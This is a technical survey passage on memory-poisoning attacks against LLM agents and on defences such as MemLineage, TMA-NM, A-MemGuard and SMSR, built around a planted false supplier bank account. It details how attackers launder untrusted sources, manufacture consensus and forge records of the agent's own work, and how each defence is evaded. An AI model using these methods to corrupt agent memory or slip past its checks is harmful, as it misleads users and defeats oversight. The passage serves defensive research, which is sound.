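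The safe limit also depends on the number of possible values. With three values, the published rule makes an observation neutral at a reliability of one third, so a channel trusted at 0.4 would add about 0.29 per item. The memory adds each new value to its list when it first receives it, so an attacker might lower the limit by mentioning a third bank account before repeating the false one. The simulation did not test this.

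In the simulation, an oracle assigned each source the trust tier that its channel deserved, so the memory system didn't have to infer or check it. In practice, a developer has to decide whether a partner's messages belong at 0.4 or 0.6, and the result of a flood depends on that choice. Developers also can't copy scores from one system to another. The 0.5 that MemSentry gives a verified outsider is a weight in a risk formula, while 0.5 in the simulation is the point at which evidence stops counting.

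The same author designed the defence and the attack, and the simulation covers only belief updating, not whether an agent would save, retrieve or act on the false value. A small demonstration with a coding assistant added those steps. A single false claim about the project's database, planted through the web channel, misled an assistant that kept all statements but did not mislead the one with capped trust. The update rule also treats every observation as separate evidence, even if all fifty come from the same page. A flood of observations through one weak channel is therefore easier to stop than several sources that seem to agree.

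### Wording the claim confidently

An attacker limited to one attempt can still choose the wording. A component of the system behind the simulation estimates a claim's reliability from its language. It gave confidently worded poison an average score of 0.96 and hedged poison 0.25. The author wrote the confident versions to sound authoritative, so the scores show that an attacker can exploit this component, but not how often real attackers would.

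Sunil and colleagues found that trust scores based mainly on content can lead a defence to reject harmless memories or accept poisoned ones. In January 2026 they reported sending 101 poisoned queries to a health-records agent protected by a defence they had designed. The agent's own model helped to score each candidate memory. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, and left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of the accepted ones were poisoned. Every accepted memory had the maximum trust score of 1.0, so a later filter based on the same score could not have removed the poisoned ones.

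Capping the score by channel fixes this part of the problem, but the model still reads the wording of any memory that reaches the context window. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether models then pay attention to the stated source. An access-control agent had to grant, deny or escalate requests from a user who could only view files. Its memory falsely stated that she was an administrator. Kwon varied the wording of this claim and ran 72 requests for each version, using models accessed between April and June 2026. The table shows how often each model granted access it should have refused.

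| Form of the false memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat statement attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat statement with a forged official source | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Hedged with "probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Presented as a rumour | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
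| Marked in the sentence as never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The repeated 81% reflects the mix of requests. The models treated the false clearance as real and granted whatever an administrator may do, refusing only requests reserved for the owner. Attributing the false memory to a user made a clear difference only for Haiku 4.5. When the false memory understated a user's clearance, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o-mini and Llama refused legitimate requests, so a general tendency to grant access does not explain the results.

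Some hedges had almost no effect. When a claim was hedged with "reportedly", four of the five models granted access as often as they did after a flat statement, and Llama granted 68% of requests. In the written reasons examined, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned that the claim was unverified in 18 of 19 such grants, while GPT-4o-mini and Llama never mentioned it. Across all forms of hearsay, the newer GPT-5.4 wrongly granted 5% of requests, compared with 27% to 54% for the original five models, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

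Kwon attributes such confident memories to memory software turning hedged remarks into plain facts when it saves them. The evidence for this step is mixed. The five notes used to test Mem0 and LangMem already stated the promotion as a fact, in a casual tone, so the software had no explicit hedge to remove. A smaller test with the memory service Zep did use hedges. Across twelve invented users, Zep never turned "probably" into a plain fact, but it turned rumours into plain facts in 11 cases and attributed claims in all 12. An instruction to keep the speaker's hedges when saving reduced wrong grants on hedged claims from 45% to 10%, without making the agent hesitate over confident, legitimate claims. The instruction would not stop an attacker who writes confidently.

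#### What a label can do

These results count against defences that record the source correctly but only print it beside the memory. When Kwon added an "unverified" tag to poisoned memories from Mem0, wrong grants fell from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. The tag also made four of the five models escalate some requests when the memory was correct, up to 74% of them for Haiku 4.5. A direct instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrong grants but made the models escalate every request, even when the memory was correct.

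Three of the models did better with a second source. When Kwon gave them access to an identity directory that showed the user's true clearance, they decided every request correctly. The directory was reliable by design, so the experiment does not show what would happen if an attacker poisoned it too.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) qualifies the claim that models ignore sources. In synthetic tests with conflicting statements, models preferred the more credible source, although repeating the less credible statement could reverse the preference. Most of Kwon's tests gave the agent a single memory and nothing to compare it with. Models may therefore use a source label to choose between conflicting claims, but neglect it when only one claim is available. The accounting agent would have only one claim when dealing with a new supplier, because the web page is its only source for the account number.

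Dash and colleagues give another reason not to rely on the model's reading of labels. Once content from several sources shares a context window, a model cannot reliably tell which source each part came from. A label is safer if ordinary software enforces it outside the model, for example by keeping the labelled memory out of the context window or refusing a payment that depends on it. Kwon's results do not count against such defences, because the models in those tests always received the false memory and made the decision themselves.

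### Behaving well first

An attacker can build up trust before attacking if scores depend on behaviour, but not if each channel has a fixed score. A web page fixed at 0, for example, stays there however many accurate facts it supplies. *SuperLocalMemory* tested behaviour-based scores with simulated agents that each performed 200 operations. One agent behaved well for 100 operations and then began writing contradictory content, and its trust score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, below the blocking threshold of 0.3. An agent that wrote poisoned content from the start ended at 0.048, while well-behaved agents ended at about 0.945.

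The defence eventually caught the patient attacker, but the paper gives only the trust scores before and after, not the number of poisoned memories stored in between. Its published update formula allows a rough estimate. If trust cannot exceed 1.0 and each bad write lowers it by 0.02, the penalty for a contradiction, a new agent could make about 42 bad writes before the system blocked it. After 100 good operations it could make about 84, though the attacker in the accounting example would need only one. The test used a different formula and started agents at 0.667 instead of 1.0, so these estimates illustrate the published design, not the experiment.

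The defence also works only if the bad writes produce a signal, such as a contradiction with existing memories. A false account number for a supplier not yet in memory contradicts nothing, and the system might even count it as consistent. Blocking the agent later does not undo the damage, because the trust score does not yet affect search ranking. Memories the attacker wrote while trusted are therefore ranked in the same way as everyone else's. The provenance records would at least help an administrator find and remove them after discovering the attack.

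### When the weak source is right

Distrusting a weak source is harmless only if the agent doesn't need anything from it. *Utility Under Attack*, published in August 2026, measured how much accuracy an agent loses when it does. The author tested his own memory system, Aegis, on 120 questions about past conversations, with Claude Sonnet 5 answering from the 15 highest-ranked memories. The attack added three plain false statements per question, all correctly labelled as untrusted. They made up 1.2% of the store, came from a single generation pass and were not adapted to the defence. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%, and the system's content filter rejected none of the 360 false memories.

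Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum that includes their similarity to the question and the trust score of their source. Untrusted content scores 0 and ordinary conversation 0.7. Other things being equal, a false memory ranks above a genuine one if its lead in similarity exceeds

0.7 × trust weight / similarity weight.

With the default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, this limit was 0.175. The false statements reused the wording of the questions, which gave them a lead of 0.32. Accuracy was 31.7%, hardly better than with no defence. The author then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the limit to 0.544, and accuracy recovered to 47.5%.

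He next labelled some harmless memories as untrusted, so that the label no longer applied only to the poison. Accuracy with the stronger weights was 70.0%, compared with 31.7% without the trust term. None of these harmless memories contained answers, so removing them also eliminated distractions and made the defence look better than it was.

A further test removed the poison and labelled the memories containing the answers as untrusted. Accuracy was 85.8% without the trust term and 4.2% with it. None of the memories containing answers ranked high enough to be retrieved. The stronger setting subtracts 0.245 from the score of every untrusted memory, while similarity can add at most 0.45, and the roughly 250 memories per question always included enough trusted ones to fill the retrieval slots. The agent said it did not know in 96.2% of its responses, which is safer than a confident error but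 leaves the memory almost useless. Real systems will rarely receive all their answers through weak channels. The author estimates that a system receiving a tenth of its answers that way would lose the ability to answer about a tenth of its answerable questions.

The capped belief memory had a similar drawback. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* sent true corrections through a channel trusted at 0.3, and accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the scenarios with the most conflicting noise. The update rule may explain why the loss was so large. When a fact has two possible values, an observation trusted at 0.3 counts as evidence for the other value, so a correct report from a weak source lowers the memory's belief in the true value. An attacker might exploit this by repeating a true fact through a weak channel until the memory rejects it. Under the published rule,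 three such reports at a trust of 0.2 would lower a true belief from 95% to about 23%. The simulated floods contained only false claims, so they could not test for this attack.

As an alternative to lowering scores, *Utility Under Attack* proposes limiting how many retrieved memories may come from untrusted channels. Weak sources could then still supply an answer, but could not fill the context window. The author has not built or tested this, and the right limit is not obvious. In his undefended test, the three false memories took up three of the 15 places, so a limit of three would have let all of them through. A limit of one would have kept out two, but the agent would still have read a false answer, and a true answer from a weak source would have had to compete with it for the same place.

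## Attacks that hide a weak source

In a laundering attack, false content still enters through a weak source, but by the time the agent uses it, its record names a more trusted source. In the accounting example, the memory would list the agent itself or one of the firm's tools as the source of the false bank account. A defence that restricts only content from web pages would then let the payment through.

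A memory can also lose its source without gaining a better one. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes this loss from laundering, in which the memory also appears to be something with more authority than its origin warrants, such as a user's preference or an approved policy. A cautious defence can restrict any memory that has no recorded source, but this does not catch a laundered memory with a trusted source on record.

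### The agent's own summary

In the simplest case, the agent itself obscures the weak source. Its note on the supplier omits where the account number came from, and the memory software correctly records the agent as the writer. When the agent retrieves the note, the number looks like something the agent had established itself. The attacker hasn't forged anything and may not know that the agent keeps notes.

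Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often models hide an untrusted source when they write memories. They gave six open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, records of tasks that included untrusted outside content, and asked each model to write a memory. They counted a memory as laundered if it presented the outside content as user history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. On cases adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, the models laundered the content 95.8% to 100% of the time. The prompt asked for a helpful memory and did not mention sources, so these rates apply to models that have not been told to track sources.

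Filters that read the finished memory did poorly. On synthetic cases with memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, agents with no defence carried out the attacker's action 93.3% of the time. A content filter lowered this to 20.0% but also blocked half of the legitimate actions. On a harder set with more indirect wording, the content filter had no effect. A prompt-injection filter had no effect on either set. The rewriting had removed the suspicious phrases that these filters look for.

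Memory software can produce similar errors without an attacker. Kwon gave Mem0 and LangMem conversations in which a user had been an administrator but had lost that role in a session that the software was not given. Both products recorded the promotion as fact, with nothing to mark it as out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the correction appeared in the same session, both products updated the note and Claude granted none.

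Even an agent without long-term memory can launder content in this way. When a session outgrows the context window, the software replaces the earlier text with a summary, a step known as compaction. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) follows such an attack in coding agents through to an executed action. It also explains that compaction is harder to guard than memory because a developer can add a check on what a memory manager chooses to store, whereas a summariser has to process everything in the window. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) proposes that whatever authorises an action within a session should read the user's complete original messages instead of a summary. That would not help with a note from an earlier session, which memory defences have to handle.

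### A trusted tool that repeats untrusted content

An attacker can also hide a weak source without any rewriting of the text. Suppose the firm trusts its email search tool because it is an authenticated internal system. The attacker sends an email with the false account number, and the agent later searches for the supplier's bank details. The tool returns the relevant passage word for word, and the agent's memory records the tool as the source. The tool has worked correctly, but the source label doesn't show who wrote the text.

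Xu and colleagues make this distinction in the defence they propose. Authentication shows that a result came from the tool, but the result is still trusted only as much as the least trusted content the tool read. To apply this rule, the software must know what the tool read, and many tools do not report this.

An attacker can also plant several items that appear to confirm one another, which is the subject of the next section.

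### Tracking ancestry with MemLineage

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, May 2026) deals with laundering by recording what each memory came from. Every writer signs its entries with a cryptographic key, so nobody can insert or alter an entry unnoticed. Signatures alone do not stop laundering, because the agent validly signs its own summary of a hostile page. MemLineage therefore also records which memories were in the context window when the agent wrote a new one. These are the new memory's parents, and each gets a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the result.

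Trust levels run from 0 for trusted content to 3 for external content. A new memory c takes the worst level among its influential parents p:

level(c) = the highest level(p) among parents with weight(p, c) > τ

The developer sets the threshold τ. The web page in the accounting example has level 3, so the agent's note about it also gets level 3. When the agent proposes a payment, MemLineage checks the memories that supply the payment details. If any of them has untrusted ancestry, MemLineage can refuse the payment, ask the user, or replace the account number with one from an authorised source such as a trusted bill. The agent can still use the note to answer ordinary questions.

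Ouyang and Hou, who designed both MemLineage and the test, first ran the test with the outside vendor's document on a scripted agent. The agent made the sensitive call when the defence checked only signatures. With ancestry tracking, the summary kept its link to the document and MemLineage blocked the call. The researchers then repeated the test with live models. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex made the call in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither did, but the samples are small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the call rates extend to 16% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 28% for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.2 never attempted the call, so its trials don't show whether the defence works.

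The result depends on how MemLineage assigns the weights. The simplest method gives a weight of 1 to everything in the context window. This is hard to evade, but it also marks notes that the untrusted page did not influence. Another method uses a second language model to estimate the influence, which can mark fewer harmless notes but may miss a real connection. If no parent's weight exceeds the threshold, MemLineage treats the new memory as trusted.

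Repeated rewriting can remove the untrusted label. In one scripted test, the untrusted source's estimated influence started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each further rewrite, to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With the threshold τ set at 0.3, the label remains for four steps and disappears at the fifth. Raising the threshold weakens the protection because the label then disappears at a higher level of influence, although a developer may think a higher number is stricter.

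Ouyang and Hou also checked what an attacker who knows the system could exploit. The defence failed when the agent saved a note without recording a parent, and when trusted material in the same context reduced the hostile source's estimated influence to 0.2. A stricter mode closed both gaps by refusing sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded parents, and by counting every link with a weight above zero. However, it also refused to act on a reminder the user had written directly into memory, because that has no parents either.

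### Fixing authority on arrival with TMA-NM

TMA-NM, which Louck describes in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (June 2026), is meant to prevent an item from being trusted because the link to its source is missing. A monitor outside the language model records the channel on which each item arrives, and the channel determines what the item can be used for. Content from users and trusted tools can support consequential actions such as payments. The agent's own notes can inform its work, and outside content cannot authorise actions. The same restriction applies to anything derived from outside content, however many times the agent rewords it.

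When the agent proposes a payment, the monitor takes the account number from the tool call and looks for untrusted memories that supplied it. If it finds none, the payment goes ahead. If it finds any, it blocks the payment unless at least two independent trusted sources confirm the account number or the user gives a new approval. The approval works once and covers only that tool, account and amount. The monitor also logs its decisions in a form that reveals later tampering.

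This rule stops the agent's summary from gaining authority if the monitor has traced the note to the web page. MemLineage has the same problem, and can treat a note as trusted when it finds no strong link. Louck acknowledges that the monitor cannot always identify which retrieved value the agent used, especially if the agent pieces together an account number from several fragments in its context window. If the monitor restricted every note written while untrusted content was present, it would behave much like MemLineage with all its weights set to 1.

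When the agent calls a tool, the monitor checks the arguments and memories the agent passes in. If any of them is untrusted, so is the output. This check alone would miss the email search, because the agent passes in only the supplier's name and the tool finds the hostile email. To cover such cases, TMA-NM also requires the tool to be on a list of authoritative sources before its output counts as trusted. The firm would have to keep its email search off that list, or the false account number would count as trusted.

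TMA-NM also restricts only consequential actions. If the user asks for the supplier's account number, the agent may still give the false one, along with its source. Louck treats such misleading answers as outside the defence's scope, and they remained frequent under every defence tested.

### The comparison in MEM-INV-Bench

Louck built a benchmark, MEM-INV-Bench, to compare TMA-NM with other kinds of defence. Its unified study ran a direct attack and three laundering attacks on eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, DeepSeek-chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-chat, Llama 4 Maverick, and Qwen3-235B. In the direct attack, the untrusted content kept its original record. The laundering attacks used the agent's summary, a tool echo and manufactured agreement. Each model faced 24 cases of each attack, or 192 cases per attack for each defence. An attack succeeded if the agent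 carried out the attacker's action, such as a payment or a data transfer.

| Defence | What it relies on | Direct ASR | Laundering ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 84% | 68% |
| Content scoring | How harmless a memory looks and how many agree | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage | Recorded links to untrusted ancestors | 0% | 47% |
| Capability control | Trust labels within the current session | 84% | 68% |
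| TMA-NM | The channel on which the content first arrived | 0% | 0% |

When no defence was in place, the laundering attacks did worse than the direct one, so laundering helps an attacker only against a defence it can deceive.

Content scoring stopped the direct attack because the poison looked hostile, but laundered text looks like an ordinary note. The version tested also approved any value that appeared in two memories. Capability control follows systems such as CaMeL and FIDES, which limit what untrusted data can do while an agent works on a task. It treats stored memories as clean, so in this study it gave the same results as no defence.

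With no defence, the attacks succeeded in 74% of cases through summaries, 68% through tool echoes and 61% through manufactured agreement. Lineage stopped manufactured agreement, because the planted items still had links to their untrusted sources. The overall success rate against lineage was 47%, which is the average of 74%, 68% and 0%. This implies that lineage gave no protection against summaries and echoes. In the study's summary attack, the link to the web page is missing, and a missing link counts as trusted. In an echo, the record has a link, but it leads to a trusted tool.

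#### A stricter lineage policy

A developer could respond by refusing any action whose ancestry is unclear. Louck tested this policy on three models.

| Policy | ASR through summaries | ASR through tool echoes | Legitimate actions allowed when ancestry was unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage, unclear ancestry trusted | 78% | 74% | 100% |
| Lineage, unclear ancestry refused | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

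The stricter policy stopped every summary attack, but it also blocked every legitimate action whose source was equally unclear. It made no difference to tool echoes, because the defence had a clear record naming a trusted tool as their source. To stop tool echoes, the defence has to trace the content back to what the tool read.

### How much the comparison shows

Louck designed TMA-NM and built the benchmark, which represents each rival defence with a short rule that Louck also wrote. The content-scoring rule, for example, stands in for systems like SuperLocalMemory, although SuperLocalMemory also scores the behaviour of the agent that writes a memory. Each rule always gives the same verdict for a given kind of record, and the language model affects only whether the agent attempts the action, so the rival defences either stop an attack completely or leave its success rate unchanged. The study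 shows how each rule responds once the attacker has disguised the source, but not how often an attacker could do so against the actual products.

The difference is substantial for MemLineage. The benchmark assumes that the summary has lost the link to its source, whereas in MemLineage's own test with the vendor's document, the link remained and the defence blocked the call. Louck's case relies on an attacker influencing the language model that estimates the weights, a weakness that Ouyang and Hou themselves describe. Their main tests used no such model and gave every parent a weight of 1. The 47% is therefore best read as the result for a lineage defence that has already lost its links.

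The content-scoring rule was also weaker than it needed to be. In a separate test on three models, Louck had a language model rate each memory for malice and varied the score at which the defence blocked it. At the most permissive setting, 55.6% of laundering attacks succeeded. With a stricter setting that still allowed every legitimate action, 25.9% did. The judge still could not separate attacks from legitimate actions, since getting attack success below 5% meant blocking two thirds of legitimate actions.

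TMA-NM's own result depends on correct channel labels. Louck states this assumption and argues that requiring two independent sources limits the damage from one compromised tool. In a test on three models, a single compromised source that vouched for an untrusted value did not get it approved. But the published procedure requires two sources only when an untrusted memory supplied the value. If a compromised tool on the trusted list supplied the false account number by itself, the monitor would find no untrusted memory and allow the payment at the first check.

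The study reports that TMA-NM allowed 100% of legitimate actions, but that figure includes only actions that trusted sources had confirmed. When a legitimate value came from a weak source and was unconfirmed, TMA-NM always asked the user instead of acting automatically. Asking is sensible for a change of bank account, but it could become tiresome for users whose agent gets most of its information from email. Another team's test, described later, also found that TMA-NM lost legitimate memories.

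Some evidence comes from outside the unified study. Louck ran TMA-NM on six models with Mem0, which actually rewrites what it stores. The attacks succeeded in 50.0% of 96 episodes without a defence and in none with TMA-NM, because the monitor keeps its labels in a separate record that Mem0 cannot change. Xu and colleagues independently reached a similar design. Their defence requires a recorded user confirmation before any purchase, change of credentials or other high-risk action, and no unauthorised action passed it in their tests. This supports keeping authority outside the text, but, like Louck, they tested their own defence and assumed that the platform labels every source correctly.

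### When the store keeps no labels

Many systems never record a source. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied one such system, in which three agents prepare company reports from a shared document store. The attacker uploads one document that reads like a compliance policy and leads the agents to include customer or patient identifiers, which the real rules prohibit. The store keeps the document without recording that it was uploaded. In later sessions the agents retrieve it alongside genuine policies and treat it as one of them. Nobody has to summarise or repeat the document to hide its source, because the store returns every document with the same standing.

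The researchers tested 70 such documents, most of them generated by a language model, and used five models as agents. In 59 of the 65 cases that met their criteria, the main model, gpt-oss-20b, cited the planted document as an authority in its written reasoning before complying. A text search for the prohibited field gave an attack success rate of 19.5%, while a language-model judge, Phi-4, gave 87.7%. The researchers attribute the gap to outputs that convey the identifier without naming the field.

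AprielGuard, a classifier trained to detect memory poisoning, flagged nothing in 508 checks. The study's abstract reports zero detections for all four classifiers, but the detailed results show that LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final outputs and WildGuard 30%. Neither ever flagged the planted documents when the agents retrieved them.

The study's term "Misattribution Gap" refers to misdiagnosis after someone notices the leak. The researchers tested three methods for diagnosing agent failures on 64 failures caused by the planted documents. One method attributed all 64 to the model. Another attributed half to the model and half to the memory, and the third gave an ambiguous answer every time. A firm that relied on the first method would retrain its model and leave the document in the store, where it would mislead the retrained model too. Provenance records would therefore be useful even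 if they blocked no attacks, because they would give investigators another way to look for the cause.

The study also provides separate evidence on capability control. FIDES blocked 99 of 101 attacks in the session in which the document arrived. By the next session it had lost the document's label in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101. This agrees with Louck's assumption that such systems do not protect stored memory, although the researchers were again comparing FIDES with a defence of their own.

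That defence writes an "external" label into the database when someone uploads a document. When an agent retrieves the document, the defence removes instructions about which fields to include. It blocked 107 of the 110 attacks. But Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent summarises the document, the system can store the summary as internal content, without the label.

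## Attacks that manufacture agreement

A defence without reliable source labels can still compare memories with one another. Consensus-based validation would flag the accounting agent's note on the new bank account because records of earlier payments show a different account. A consensus attack adds more notes supporting the new account until the old one becomes the outlier. The attacker doesn't need to disguise the source of these notes, because the defence compares only their content.

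### How A-MemGuard finds the outlier

In October 2025, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, proposed comparing the conclusions that memories lead to instead of their wording. They argue that a planted memory can look sensible by itself and do harm only in combination with a particular request, so checking it alone is unreliable. Their defence handles each query in five steps:

1. The agent retrieves the four memories closest to the query.
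2. For each memory separately, a language model writes out the reasoning that leads from that memory to an answer, and reduces it to a chain of entities and relations.
3. A judge model reads all four chains and writes a "consensus plan" from the most frequent or most coherent line of reasoning.
4. The judge compares each chain with the plan. If a chain is inconsistent with it, A-MemGuard withholds the memory behind that chain from the agent.
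5. A-MemGuard saves the inconsistent chain in a separate store of "lessons". Before the agent acts, it searches this store for chains that resemble the planned action, and if it finds any, the agent has to reconsider.

Wei and colleagues chose a language model as the judge because numerical rules did worse. When they flagged chains by distance from the average chain, attacks on a health-records agent still succeeded at least 72.3% of the time at every threshold they tried.

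The A-MemGuard abstract reports that the defence cut attack success rates by over 95%. That figure fits the retrieval results, but no end-to-end result in the main tests reaches it. Under the AgentPoison attack on the health-records agent, retrieval success fell from 100% to about 2% or less, while end-to-end success fell from 100% to between 6.4% and 36.2%, depending on the model (GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-8B) and the retriever. On a question-answering agent, end-to-end success started between 28.2% and 53.8% and fell to between 18.0% and 42.9%. Against MINJA, it fell from 66.7% to 25.6% on GPT-4o-mini and from 66.3% to 23.3% on Llama-3.1-8B. These reductions are still useful, but the same team designed the defence and ran the tests.

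### The majority it depends on

Wei and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the agent's memory is malicious, but their method requires the stronger condition that malicious memories are a minority of the four it compares. Retrieval picks the memories closest to the query rather than an even sample of the store, so four malicious notes worded to match the query can fill all four places, even in a store of 10,000.

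Their tests probably never put the defence in that position. They followed the AgentPoison set-up, in which Chen and colleagues planted only two records in the health-records agent's memory. If Wei and colleagues also planted two, the poisoned records could at most tie with the honest ones. They also found that the defence worked better when it compared more memories. With Llama-3.1-8B, end-to-end attack success fell from 42.1% when the agent retrieved two memories to 4.3% when it retrieved eight. This drop would be expected if the number of poisoned records stayed the same while more honest ones joined the comparison. An attacker could respond by planting more poisoned records.

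Wei and colleagues compared the relations extracted from benign and malicious interactions and found an overlap of less than 1%. This suggests that a defence can separate the two groups, but not that it can identify which one is benign. A-MemGuard uses size or coherence to identify the benign group.

In the accounting example, suppose the attacker gets the agent to save three notes about the new account, each worded like a future request to pay the supplier. When the invoice arrives, the agent retrieves these notes and one genuine payment record. The consensus plan is to pay the new account, so A-MemGuard withholds the genuine record as the outlier. It then saves the reasoning behind that record as a lesson. Lessons are meant to stop errors from reinforcing themselves, but this one could trigger a warning when the agent later plans to pay the old account, and so reinforce the attacker's claim.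 This effect follows from the published design, but nobody appears to have tested it.

### Testing A-MemGuard with repeated claims

In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested A-MemGuard in October 2026 on MPBench attacks that repeat one claim in several paraphrases. An attack counted as successful if the agent's answer endorsed the planted claim or acted on it, but not if the answer only reported what a document said. They also designed SAFE-Mem, one of the defences in the comparison. The table omits 18 cases with four copies because they are too few to interpret.

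| Copies | Cases | Model | No defence | A-MemGuard | SAFE-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 344 | GPT-4o-mini | 45.1% | 36.0% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 226 | GPT-4o-mini | 76.5% | 68.1% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 344 | GPT-5.6-terra | 28.2% | 17.7% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 226 | GPT-5.6-terra | 36.7% | 14.2% | 3.1% |

On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate (ASR) against A-MemGuard nearly doubled when the number of copies rose from three to five. Li, Kang and colleagues attribute the rise to the copies becoming the consensus that A-MemGuard checks against, but the undefended agent's ASR rose by almost the same amount. A-MemGuard stopped about nine in every hundred attacks with three copies and about eight with five, so its effect hardly changed. On GPT-5.6-terra, it let fewer attacks through with five copies than with three.

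The set-up makes the effect of a poisoned majority hard to isolate. The agent retrieved four memories per query, so three copies could already outnumber the unpoisoned ones. The rows use different attack cases, and those with five copies may have been stronger for other reasons. The repetition may also have helped the claims get past the agent's summariser, as Dash and colleagues intended, before A-MemGuard compared any memories. A clearer test would use one attack, add one copy at a time, and record how many of the compared memories were poisoned.

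A-MemGuard also lowered accuracy when there was no attacker. On questions about long conversations, the share of correct answers fell from 50.2% to 38.1% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 50.4% to 19.7% with Claude Haiku 5.5. It barely changed with GPT-4o-mini. People often mention a fact only once, so the memory that holds the answer may be the one that differs from the other three.

SAFE-Mem gives each claim a level without comparing it with other memories. The level is the lower of how strongly the claim would bind the agent and how much its channel can establish. The agent may report a claim from a web page but may not adopt it as a preference, a rule or a permission. Fifty copies have the same level as one, which explains why SAFE-Mem's results barely changed with the number of copies. On MPBench as a whole, it also kept most of what users had explicitly asked the agent to remember. Its recall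 with GPT-5.6-terra was 86.3%, compared with 9.6% for TMA-NM, which blocked about as many attacks. SAFE-Mem does not stop false facts that work without becoming a preference, a rule or a permission. For example, if a user asks what a web page says, the agent may still pass on the page's false claim.

### Forged records that cite one another

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, July 2026) presents FARMA, an attack designed to get past consensus checks by planting false records of the agent's own reasoning. The attacker first writes three records stating that the agent has already carried out a safety step, such as validating patient data, then adds ten more that cite the earlier ones as precedent. The agent skips the step because it is recorded as done in the agent's own memory, even though none of the records contains an instruction to skip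 it.

In FARMA, the attacker needs write access to the memory and labels every record as the agent's verified work. The attack therefore combines manufactured agreement with a forged source, and suite designers who place it on a consensus rung should note both.

On a health-records agent, FARMA succeeded in all 50 trials with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, both without a defence and with A-MemGuard. With GPT-4o-mini, A-MemGuard lowered success from 52% to 46% on a question-answering agent and from 48% to 38% on a shopping agent. With 50 trials each, differences this small could be due to chance. Karamchandani and colleagues suggest that these two agents resisted more often because they could also see retrieved passages or product listings when deciding. The health-records agent had only the forged history as evidence.

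A-MemGuard did not stop FARMA, but the results don't show that the mutual citations were the reason. Karamchandani and colleagues give no success rates for the three initial records alone. Their clean comparison runs started with an empty memory. If the attacked runs did too, there were no legitimate records to contradict the forged ones, and any consensus check would have failed. Their version of A-MemGuard also compares new entries with clusters of stored ones, whereas the original compares reasoning at query time.

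A defence can check such records against evidence the attacker cannot write, instead of judging them by their agreement. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, reproduced FARMA's 100% success on three undefended models and proposed a separate log of completed safety steps that only the agent's trusted code can write. If thirteen notes claim a validation that is absent from this log, the defence disregards them. This works for actions the agent itself performs, but the agent has no such log for a supplier's change of bank.

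### Drawing memories at random

An attacker finds it harder to secure a majority if the defence doesn't always compare the highest-ranked memories. Suppose the agent finds 20 candidate memories, 5 of them poisoned, and draws 5 at random. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the probability that at least three of the five are poisoned is

[C(5,3) × C(15,2) + C(5,4) × C(15,1) + C(5,5)] / C(20,5) = 1,126 / 15,504,

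or about 7%. If 10 of the 20 candidates are poisoned, the probability is 50%. By contrast, an attacker who controls 3 of a fixed top 5 has a majority every time. The same three memories would form a majority in fewer than 1% of random draws from 20 candidates.

*SMSR* (Sharma, June 2026) presents a defence that uses random draws and has a proven limit on attack success. It addresses what Sharma calls multi-session memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants content in one session that affects users in later ones. SMSR first discards memories that lack a valid cryptographic signature, which excludes anything written to the database without going through the agent. To counter attackers who are legitimate users, it then retrieves 20 candidate memories, draws 5 at random, and has the model answer from those. It does this five times. A judge model classifies the answers as correct, malicious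 or neither, and SMSR returns an answer from the most common class.

The proof makes a pessimistic assumption, that a single poisoned memory is enough to corrupt a draw. If t of the m candidates are poisoned, a draw of k memories contains no poison with probability

p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k).

The attacker can win only if at least three of the five draws contain poison, so the probability of that is the upper limit on attack success. The next table compares this limit with the chance of a poisoned majority in a single draw, where each draw takes 5 of 20 candidates. Sharma gives the limits for one, two and three poisoned candidates, and the other values follow from the same formulas.

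| Poisoned candidates | Poisoned majority in one draw | At least one poisoned memory in one draw | Limit on attack success over five draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 45% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 60% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 7% | 81% | about 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 98% | over 99% |

With five poisoned candidates, the guarantee provides almost no protection. If the model went wrong only when most of its memories were poisoned, the attacker would win about 0.3% of the votes instead of up to 95%. Random draws therefore work better when it takes more poisoned memories to mislead the model.

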